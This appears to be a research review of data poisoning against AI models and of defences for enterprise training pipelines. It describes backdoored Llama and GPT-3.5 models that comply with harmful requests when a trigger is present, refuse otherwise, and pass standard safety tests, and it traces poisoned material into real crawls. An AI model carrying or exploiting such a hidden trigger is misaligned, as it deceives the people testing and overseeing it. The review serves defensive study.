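Photographs that a model classifies correctly throughout normal training were harder to attack. The researchers trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each photograph was labeled correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane photographs most often labeled correctly, compared with 93.83% on the 50 least often labeled correctly.

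Adding more poisoned images did not close the gap between easy and hard targets. In a smaller test with ten photographs in each group, poisoning 0.1% of the training images (50 images) gave a 70% success rate on easy targets. Reaching the same rate on hard targets took 1.5% (750 images), or 15 times as many. Poisoning 5% raised the rate on hard targets only to 72.5%. Because the number needed depends so much on the target, a single value of n for this attack would mean little.

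The difference between easy and hard targets remained when the researchers used a pretrained model and trained only its last layer on 2,500 images, which is closer to how a company fine-tunes. One attack succeeded on 28.4% of the easy targets and 1.2% of the hard ones, and another succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively.

The 79% average therefore understates the chance of success for an attacker who will settle for any error, because they can pick a photograph on which the attack nearly always works. It may greatly overstate the chance for an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified.

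The CIFAR-10 figures should not be applied to language models or to backdoors. The study leaves out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger. Its method for predicting which targets are hard also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories with only 500 training images each. The researchers think their models learned it too poorly for the record of correct labels to be very informative. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the model, so an outsider would probably do worse.

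### What later clean training removes

A company may fine-tune a model on a public dataset first and then on its own data. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, continued fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero within 100,000 examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Examples that contradict the planted behaviour weaken it much faster. The researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo models to answer in German after a trigger, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. With 100 of these examples, the attack's success rate fell below 30%, but even 1,000 did not remove the behaviour completely. As in the similar Pythia test, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against.

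Results from small models may also understate the risk. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They suggest that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was easier to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of the model.

### What ordinary acceptance tests miss

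Companies usually check a fine-tuned model's general abilities and whether it refuses harmful requests before they deploy it. Souly and colleagues ran such tests on a Llama model that had learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present but refused all of them when it was absent, so it would have passed a standard safety test.

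The table shows its results on 100 questions from each of four public tests, alongside those of the original model and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easier set, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Science questions, harder set, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
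| Harmless questions that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

A company that chose between the two fine-tuned models based on the first three rows would have picked the poisoned one. The researchers attribute part of the drop in both models' scores to the tests, which ask for the letter of the right answer, while the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers. They suggest the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. The rise in refusals in the last row is weak evidence of poisoning, because most of it also appears without poison, and with 100 questions, the ten-point difference between the fine-tuned models could be chance.

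Testing with phrases that resemble the trigger (near-triggers) would reveal more, since this model complied with about 7% of the harmful requests that contained one. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger can find such phrases only by luck. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy on near-triggers fell after poisoning and recovered quickly during further training on clean data, so this sign of poisoning can fade before anyone tests the finished model.

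In the tests on Llama and the other models in *Pick Your Poison*, the planted behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to inputs without the trigger. If the true rate were 1%, a tester who read 100 answers would have about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. An automatic test that reports only an average score would probably not show it. The paper didn't test its selected examples against methods for detecting poison, so it is unknown whether those examples are easier or harder to find than random ones.

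Targeted attacks are even harder to detect. If a model misclassifies one chosen photograph among the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* suggests that defenders identify their most vulnerable inputs in advance and check those more closely, but the finished model's confidence doesn't reliably identify them. In one comparison, a clean model's average confidence was at least 99.8% for each of two groups of plane photographs, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. Only the record of the model's predictions during training distinguished the two groups.

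## What has been found in real crawls, datasets and models

People publish text and images meant to spoil AI training, and researchers have traced some of this material into Common Crawl and, in one case, into a finished dataset. Showing that it altered a model people use is much harder, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on and can't train a second copy that leaves out the suspect data. Nobody seems to have documented an attacker buying lapsed domains or timing Wikipedia edits to alter a company's model.

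### The search for poisoned image domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They reasoned that a domain used in the attack would have changed owner since the dataset's release and would serve different images from the ones the maintainer saw. Either change alone can have an innocent cause, so they looked for domains with both. They took the date of each domain's last purchase from public registration records.

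Researchers who had the original CC3M image files checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them for two signs of poisoning, a lapsed registration and changed images. When they compared images by appearance, only one domain showed both signs. Its new owner was a domain squatter, who buys names to resell them or profit from stray visitors, and the domain returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone downloading CC3M at that point would have paired the advertisement with the original captions, but nothing suggests that the squatter had AI in mind. Comparing cryptographic hashes instead turned up two more domains whose registrations had lapsed, but these still had their original owners, who had only saved the images in a different encoding.

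The researchers did not have LAION-400M's original images, only the numbers that CLIP had computed from them, so they could compare images only by appearance. By August 2022, 183 million images no longer closely matched the originals. These were spread over 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, too many to investigate, so the researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many of the inspected domains still belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and none appeared malicious.

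This search would probably have caught a large, cheap attack, since the domains that give the most images per dollar are the most likely to be among the 700. It could easily have missed a small one. If 100 of the 4.2 million domains had been malicious, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them. The search would also have missed websites that an attacker had hacked rather than bought, and images that an attacker had made to resemble the originals. It covered two of the ten datasets and ended in 2022, and no one seems to have published a repeat.

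### Protest tools and what Common Crawl saved

There is better evidence of deliberate tampering by opponents of AI, who discuss it openly. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected posts from 25 Reddit communities and followed the output of tools that people described there. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions in communities devoted to the dispute over AI.

The researchers studied two kinds of tool. A crawler trap, or tarpit, answers an AI company's crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. In one test, a crawler reached the end of an ordinary website after 395 requests, but after 1,500 requests to a trap called Iocaine it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, targets the model rather than the crawler. Website owners forward crawlers' requests to it, and it returns text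 and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

To find out whether any of this output reached a public crawl, Zhang and colleagues gathered 173 candidate addresses from the posts and narrowed them to eight endpoints, meaning public addresses that served generated content. A domain can appear in Common Crawl's archive without any of its poisoned pages, so they downloaded every archived copy of the endpoints' pages and checked its contents. The table covers the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

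| Endpoint | Pages saved | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Common Crawl saves roughly two billion items a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). So the 564 documents are about one in 20 million of the items saved in those six months.

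The true number is higher, because the count omits 4,353 documents in Common Crawl from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Zhang and colleagues excluded these sites because no post in their sample had disclosed them. Other people may also run such tools without mentioning it on Reddit.

It is less clear whether ordinary website owners who install these tools get anything into the crawl. The tools' developers ran all three endpoints whose output reached it. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight. The output of two other endpoints stayed out of the archive because one blocked AI crawlers and the other produced its text only in a visitor's browser.

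### Defective code that passes the filters

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic and misuse of software libraries. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the 164 code responses and 69.6% of the 158 text responses. The true rate for code probably lies between 59% and 74%. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much worse the service's code is than ordinary code, which also has bugs.

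The researchers then ran the code through the public curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited samples it kept, 65.2% were defective, about the same proportion as before filtering. The pipeline checks whether a file has the form of source code, not whether the program does what it should.

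The share of text that survived depended on the pipeline. The table shows this share for each kind of text in three public pipelines, each named after the dataset it produced.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
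| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the average crawled page, partly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. Real technical documentation, which the poisoned text imitates, is a better comparison. C4's filters removed about the same share of each, and FineWeb's removed a larger share of the real documentation than of the poisoned text.

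Whether a page survived filtering depended on its format, and none of the pipelines removed text for being wrong. The blogger's trap serves meaningless text, yet 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% survived C4's. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages, although other steps in that pipeline then removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text. In Graf and colleagues' earlier simulation, a planted comment's survival also depended mostly on the page around it.

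StarCoder2's makers take their data from code repositories, not web pages, so the code test shows only what would happen if someone uploaded Poison Fountain's code to a public repository. A tool for doing that exists, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much poisoned code people have uploaded.

### One page in FineWeb

Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training dataset, so Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset built from crawls up to June 2025. Poison Fountain did not exist yet, so Nepenthes was the only one of the three endpoints that could have contributed pages. Common Crawl had saved 53 Nepenthes pages in four crawls that year. The researchers scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, which contained 36 of the 53 pages, and found one of the 36.

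The identification is solid because the page's timestamp matches the one in Common Crawl to the second. The researchers' reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, and 3.0% of 36 is 1.08, so one page is about what we would expect. A single page can't confirm the rate precisely, but it suggests that the reproduction behaves much like the real pipeline. The two unscanned crawls might contain another page or none.

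Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material. One page of nonsense among 443 million documents would almost certainly have no noticeable effect. Poison Fountain's output differs from the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because its errors vary between responses and share no trigger. It is closer to general damage, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. Claims that the service works appear in 39.5% of the threads in its own Reddit community, where the developer writes more than half of the posts, but nobody has published a measurement that supports them.

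### Nightshade as protest and self-protection

Visual artists use different tools, often for different reasons. Glaze, released by a University of Chicago team in 2023, changes a picture slightly so that a model can't easily learn to copy the artist's style. Nightshade, which the same team released in January 2024, changes pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. Zhang and colleagues note that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days.

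Nightshade fits the definition of data poisoning, but its users alter their own work and post it on their own pages, and it affects only those who copy the work for training. Ben Zhao, the computer scientist who leads the project, says AI companies disrespect artists' copyright by training on their work without permission, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023). He hopes the tool will deter the companies and return some power to artists. Longreads' *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) describes Nightshade as a collective response, since protecting one artist at a time did nothing to stop the scraping. *Pick Your Poison*, an article in the *Brown Political Review*, reports that the artist Kelly McKernan, who joined a 2023 lawsuit against Stability AI, regards Glaze as a weapon against such companies.

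An altered picture can serve these purposes without reaching a model. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, argues that if a company learns to detect and discard altered pictures, the artist's work still stays out of the training data, as the artist asked. It presents the poison mainly as a reason for companies to respect requests not to crawl a site. An artist may therefore count a low probability of inclusion as a success, unlike an attacker who wants to change a model.

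AI developers have said little about the subject. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review the company was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse." The article presents this as a hint that the tools work, but a company would probably prepare for attacks whether or not they had succeeded. The company's objection has some merit, because an altered picture harms whoever trains on it, including a university group or a small developer who would have respected the artist's wishes if asked. Of the 14 posts criticizing such tools that Zhang and colleagues found in pro-AI Reddit communities, six questioned whether the tools work and none opposed their use in principle.

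In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image generator, produced for a chosen word. The damage also spread to related words. For example, poisoning "dog" can also spoil "wolf" and "puppy", according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025).

Other tests give reason to doubt that pictures altered for one model will affect a later one. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined protective changes designed on an older version of Stable Diffusion to disrupt a user teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. Most of the changes had no effect on Stable Diffusion XL, and the researchers weren't sure why. The test did not involve pretraining, and the pictures were not specifically Nightshade ones. *Adversarial Perturbations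 Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that an updated version of Glaze protected a cartoonist's work no better than the old one against someone determined to copy the style.

No one seems to have measured Nightshade's effect on an image generator released by a company. There is also no public count of the altered pictures online or of those developers have collected, so the download figure measures little beyond how many people were interested in the tool.

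### Chatbots that repeated the Pravda network

The best-known claim that outsiders have altered commercial AI systems concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

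NewsGuard's summary mainly describes "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds through web search while it answers. Some press reports turned this into a claim about training, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), which said the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) files the case under a more careful title, which describes the network as "allegedly" seeding AI models.

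Blocking Pravda's sites would stop a chatbot from retrieving their claims but would not remove claims it had learned in training. Auditors can't tell whether a chatbot with web search retrieved a claim or learned it in training unless they turn the search off.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a second audit in April 2025 and got very different figures. ("Grooming" is a common name for flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it.) They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

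They used three kinds of prompt, and the citations were unevenly divided among them. Each prompt produced 32 answers.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on obscure claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts. That doesn't quite follow, since a propagandist could choose obscure topics because nobody else covers them. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, makes a similar point in arguing that the two audits are compatible. The table does show that the network's reach was narrow, because a user who asked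 about a well-known falsehood did not get a Pravda link.

The averages hide large differences between chatbots. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which cited Pravda in close to a third of its 104 answers. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but hardly ever cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from training, other websites or guesswork, and the audit can't show which.

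Neither audit settles how common the problem is. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. They also accuse it of counting answers that flagged the claim as false, although the breakdown in The Decoder lists those answers separately. Their own study tested only 13 claims, all in English, and they call it preliminary. The two audits also used different chatbots and prompts, so the difference between 33% and 5% can't be read as a trend. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published a retest in November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit, but the author called it anecdotal.

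Both audits provide almost no evidence about training. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that all four chatbots had web search and could trigger it on their own.

### Whether Pravda articles reached training data

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for Pravda articles. The archive held only 37 from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is far more than the 564 documents from the protest tools, but only about one in 600,000 of the items Common Crawl would have saved in that year.

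Claims from Pravda sites may also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an earlier investigation with the research group CheckFirst, found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites as sources. A Wikipedia snapshot would include whatever an editor had written based on those sources, even if it contained none of the Pravda articles' text.

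Some developers now remove the network's pages from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers excluded domains sanctioned by the EU, including Pravda's, and believe they were the first to filter state propaganda this way. A page's presence in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that a particular model trained on it.

DFRLab looked for traces of Pravda articles in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not had chatbot training. They gave it the first sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word has almost certainly seen it in training. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not detect those articles. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future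 models, but has not measured this.

In the same test on other material, the model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. It reproduced no text from a site in Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

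The Doppelgänger result is weak evidence for DFRLab's conclusion that material in a crawl doesn't always get into a model, although the conclusion is true in general. Models usually memorise only text that appears many times in their training data, so Doppelgänger's pages could have been in that data without the model being able to reproduce them. The RT result shows that the article was in the training data, but not that it made the model's answers about Ukraine worse, because DFRLab did not compare the model with one trained without the article.

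### Chinese state media in commercial models

The most thorough evidence that published text has influenced deployed models concerns Chinese news articles that the state scripted or selected, probably without models in mind. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 of these articles and searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the dataset through copies elsewhere.

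The researchers then tested whether commercial models had seen such text by giving each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the dataset. In a 2026 update, Messing, one of the paper's authors, found that newer models complete substantially more of the distinctive phrases.

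Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state-scripted news, then gave it ordinary chatbot training in English. After the model had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the time its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about the same topics, or on random Chinese web pages, shifted its answers in the same direction but by less, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of adding Chinese text.

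The same number of articles would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining than in this experiment, so the result is not a new estimate of n. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese, and the researchers added the articles at the end, where no later Chinese text could dilute them.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models described the government more favourably in the languages of countries with more state control of the media. Either pattern could have other causes, such as a generally more favourable tone in writing in those languages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the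 combined results.

They also believe the influence has so far been unintentional, in which case it isn't data poisoning. Governments wrote these articles to persuade people, and AI companies collected them because they were free and plentiful. But if these articles can shift a model, text written for that purpose presumably can too. The opportunity is greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which compiles 118 million state media articles, reports that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the web data for some languages, with Uyghur the highest.

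### Published, collected or learned

For each case, the table lists separately whether someone published bad data, whether the data entered a dataset, and whether it changed a model. News reports often treat these three findings as one.

| Case | Published | Found in a crawl or dataset | Effect on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains in CC3M and LAION-400M | One squatter's advertisement | Anyone downloading CC3M would have received it | No evidence |
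| Poison Fountain | Yes, since December 2025 | 14 documents in Common Crawl | Not measured |
| Nepenthes | Yes, since January 2025 | 495 documents in the 2026 crawls and one page in FineWeb | Not measured |
| Nightshade | Yes, amount unknown | No public count | Not measured outside experiments |
| Pravda network | 3.6 million articles in 2024 | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl | Chatbots with web search repeated its claims; effect through training unknown |
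| RT article on laboratories | Yes | At least 17 copies in Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 can recite it; effect on other answers unknown |
| Chinese state-coordinated news | Yes, but for human readers | 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX | Commercial models recite phrases; indirect evidence that it shifts their answers |

The last column would look much the same if a few careful attacks had succeeded. Researchers know where to look for protesters, who announce what they do, and for propaganda networks, which publish too much to go unnoticed. Someone who had planted a backdoor would keep it secret, and ordinary tests could easily miss it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence against large, clumsy attacks but much weaker evidence against small, targeted ones.

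## What the findings mean for enterprise data pipelines

A company can't wait for a confirmed attack before deciding how to protect its training data, because a careful attack might never be detected. It can work out how exposed it is by asking who chose the data, who can look at it, and what an outsider would have to do to change it. The answers differ for a model bought from a supplier, a public fine-tuning set, and a model the company trains itself.

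Companies have worried about poisoning for years. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Poisoning was the most common choice for the attack that would do them the most harm, yet 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews recorded what organisations feared rather than attacks they had experienced, and the sample is too small to represent industry as a whole.

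### Buying a model from a supplier

A company that uses a supplier's model usually can't see the training data, so only the supplier can search it for planted text. The pretraining attacks reach the company through the data the supplier accepted. A few developers publish their training data, such as Dolma 3, and a customer could at least search that data for claims about its own products. With most commercial models, the customer has to ask the supplier about the data.

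The NSA guidance says that, besides certifying their training data, suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A buyer could ask for this evidence, which would be more informative than the certificate. For example, a supplier could plant harmless backdoors in its own pretraining data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and report how many survived. But the guidance also describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" for which no one can yet prescribe precise methods.

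The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A customer may learn from this summary that a model was trained on web crawls or Wikipedia, but won't be able to tell from it whether any of the pages were poisoned.

A customer that downloads a model can check its hash or signature, at almost no cost, to confirm that it is the file the supplier released. This check won't detect a backdoor that the model learned during pretraining, because the backdoor was already in the file when the supplier released it. The customer can also test the model's behaviour, but the poisoned Llama model in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have passed a standard safety test.

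Using several suppliers gives limited protection because they may all draw on the same public sources. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. A planted comment that reaches the crawl could therefore end up in the training data for models from several developers.

A customer that finds a backdoor can't retrain the model on better data, but it can switch to another model or fine-tune on examples that contradict the planted behaviour. In experiments, this fine-tuning weakened known backdoors but didn't always remove them.

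### Using a public fine-tuning set

A company that uses a public fine-tuning set can read every example in it. This is useful because a few dozen poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' tests. Assuming one minute per example, one person could read 1,000 examples in about 17 hours, but 100,000 would take most of a working year.

A reader would probably have noticed the poisoned examples in those tests, since they paired dangerous requests with helpful answers. Altered preference labels are much harder to spot. In the label-flipping study's largest dataset, the attacker changed only about 4% of the labels. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a reviewer couldn't easily tell a dishonest annotator from one with different tastes.

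The company also has to trust the publisher's account of where the examples came from. If the publisher built the set from older collections, the company would have to trace each of those too.

### Training in-house on public data

A company that trains its own model on public data chooses the sources and filters, and can inspect any page or picture it downloads. But it is directly exposed to attacks through lapsed domains, Wikipedia edits and comments, and there is usually far too much data for anyone to read. The company has to trust that the dataset's maintainer saw good data when compiling its list of links, and that volunteers or site owners removed most of the bad data.

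The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few companies could check it, so most would use a supplier's pretrained model instead. That model was probably trained on web-crawled data too, so following the advice would shift the problem to a supplier better equipped to deal with it, but wouldn't remove it.

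Some companies also retrain their models on what users send them, and the clearest documented attacks have targeted these systems. NIST describes three. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and caused it to misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning after release, so the attackers didn't have to guess which web pages a developer would collect. A company that retrains on user data should probably protect that data before it worries about lapsed domains.

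A system that retrieves public pages to answer questions, but does not train on them, needs different controls. The company can limit which sites the system searches, and removing a bad page from the index takes effect at the next question, without retraining.

### Whether real attackers have the access that researchers assume

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 practitioners. It found that all six could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they would rarely have. The survey came out before Souly and colleagues' results and can't show how many companies train on public data today.

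Buying lapsed domains requires the least of the attacks on public data, since the attacker in Carlini and colleagues' study needs only a published list and some money. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study can post comments and test them against publicly released filters beforehand, but doesn't know which pages a developer will use. Either attacker could be an ordinary outsider. NIST calls poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because it requires control over training, but acknowledges in the same document that someone with little money could control part of a public dataset. Both statements can be true if the difficulty is in reaching a particular victim.

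Experiments that count poisoned examples start with the poison already in the training data, which is realistic for a small public fine-tuning set but much less so for a web crawl. *Pick Your Poison* selects the most effective examples, which is most realistic if the company uses a public dataset with an open model and changes neither.

A backdoor works only if someone also supplies its trigger after the model is in use. Anyone can do this with a public chatbot, and an outsider can do it with an internal tool if the tool reads incoming emails or invoices. The company can judge this risk better than researchers can, because it knows who can send text to its model.

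### Pinning versions and recording sources

Suppose a manufacturer wants an assistant to answer its engineers' questions. It downloads an open language model, continues pretraining it on Wikipedia articles about engineering, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 public questions and answers from 20 contributors. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

The manufacturer begins by pinning versions. It records the exact release of the model, the Wikipedia dump and the question set it uses, and saves its own copies. If somebody later replaces one of the files online, the company's training data stays the same. But pinning also preserves any poison already in the files and keeps out later corrections. A company that had pinned the original LAION-5B would still have the links that LAION removed in 2024 unless somebody acted on the announcement. If a dataset is a list of URLs, pinning the list preserves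 only the addresses, so the company must store the images as well.

Next, the manufacturer records the source, download date and hash of each item. If a contributor later turns out to be malicious, the manufacturer can find everything that person supplied. It can also use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the stored files since the download, but not whether the data was good when it arrived.

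The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. Before each training run, the company would check the database's certificate and, if the check failed, abandon the run and audit the data. The agency also recommends saving every permanently edited version of an item as a new entry, so keeping three edited versions of each picture would roughly quadruple the storage. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time and storage such a system needs, or how much it delays training.

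### Waiting for corrections and comparing copies

Quarantining new data helps only if somebody checks it in the meantime. A saved Wikipedia dump doesn't change in quarantine, but Wikipedia's public edit history shows which edits volunteers have since reverted. The manufacturer could remove those from its copy without waiting for Wikipedia to change its procedures. Based on Carlini and colleagues' estimate for a one-day delay, this would probably catch about 90% of the bad edits that volunteers eventually revert. The manufacturer would get the data a day later and would have to match reversions to the saved text, and nobody has measured how much work that takes. For the question set, waiting gives other users time to report problems, but there is no evidence on how often they would notice any.

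The manufacturer could also compare two successive monthly dumps and keep only passages that appear in both. An attacker would then have to get the same text into both dumps or keep it online for the month between them. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of succeeding and the two were independent, the chance of succeeding twice would be about 0.4%. The real figure is probably higher, because an article that nobody watches one month is likely to go unwatched the next. The manufacturer would also lose everything written or reworded since the earlier dump, which matters little for articles about steel beams but a lot for articles about recent events. Neither waiting nor comparing would remove a false statement that volunteers never noticed.

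For web crawls, where no volunteers review the pages, the NSA suggests a consensus approach that Carlini and colleagues first proposed. A developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the developer would discard everything that appears on only one, and no one has measured how much that is. The guidance also recommends deduplication, which has to come after this check because it removes the repeated copies that the check counts. Repetition is also weak evidence that text is trustworthy, since the Pravda network published millions of articles across its websites, and text that it repeated on many of them could pass the check.

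### Reading a sample from every source

The manufacturer can't read all 20,000 questions and answers, so it reads 500. Suppose a newcomer contributed 200 of the 20,000, and 50 of those are poisoned. A random sample of 500 from the whole set has about a 72% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If the manufacturer instead reads 25 from each of the 20 contributors, it is almost certain to see at least one and will see about six on average. Several odd examples from one person are also easier to recognise than a single one among 500. At a minute per example, either sample takes a little over eight hours to read.

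Sampling by source works well when the poison comes from a small source, but it has no such advantage when an attacker divides the examples among many accounts or spreads comments over unrelated websites. It also depends on the reader recognising poisoned examples, some of which look entirely ordinary.

Reading random samples to find poisoned pages becomes impractical for large collections. If 250 of ten million pages were poisoned, a reader would need to check about 120,000 random pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per page, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

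Automatic checks cost less to run but have a similar weakness. NIST reports that cleaning methods that look for unusual examples work better when an attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. An older method discards any example that makes the model less accurate when added. This could catch examples meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

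### Testing the model and keeping the means to retrain

Before release, the manufacturer compares the new model with the old one on its own engineering questions. This would catch general damage and some false claims, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

NIST's taxonomy lists backdoor detection methods that try to reconstruct a trigger or inspect the model for signs of one. Most were built for image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. One requires training thousands of extra models to learn what a poisoned model looks like, which few companies would pay for. The taxonomy also cites a result that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack.

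A different approach provides a guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on its part, so k poisoned examples can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The leading answer is therefore safe if

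lead over the runner-up > 2k

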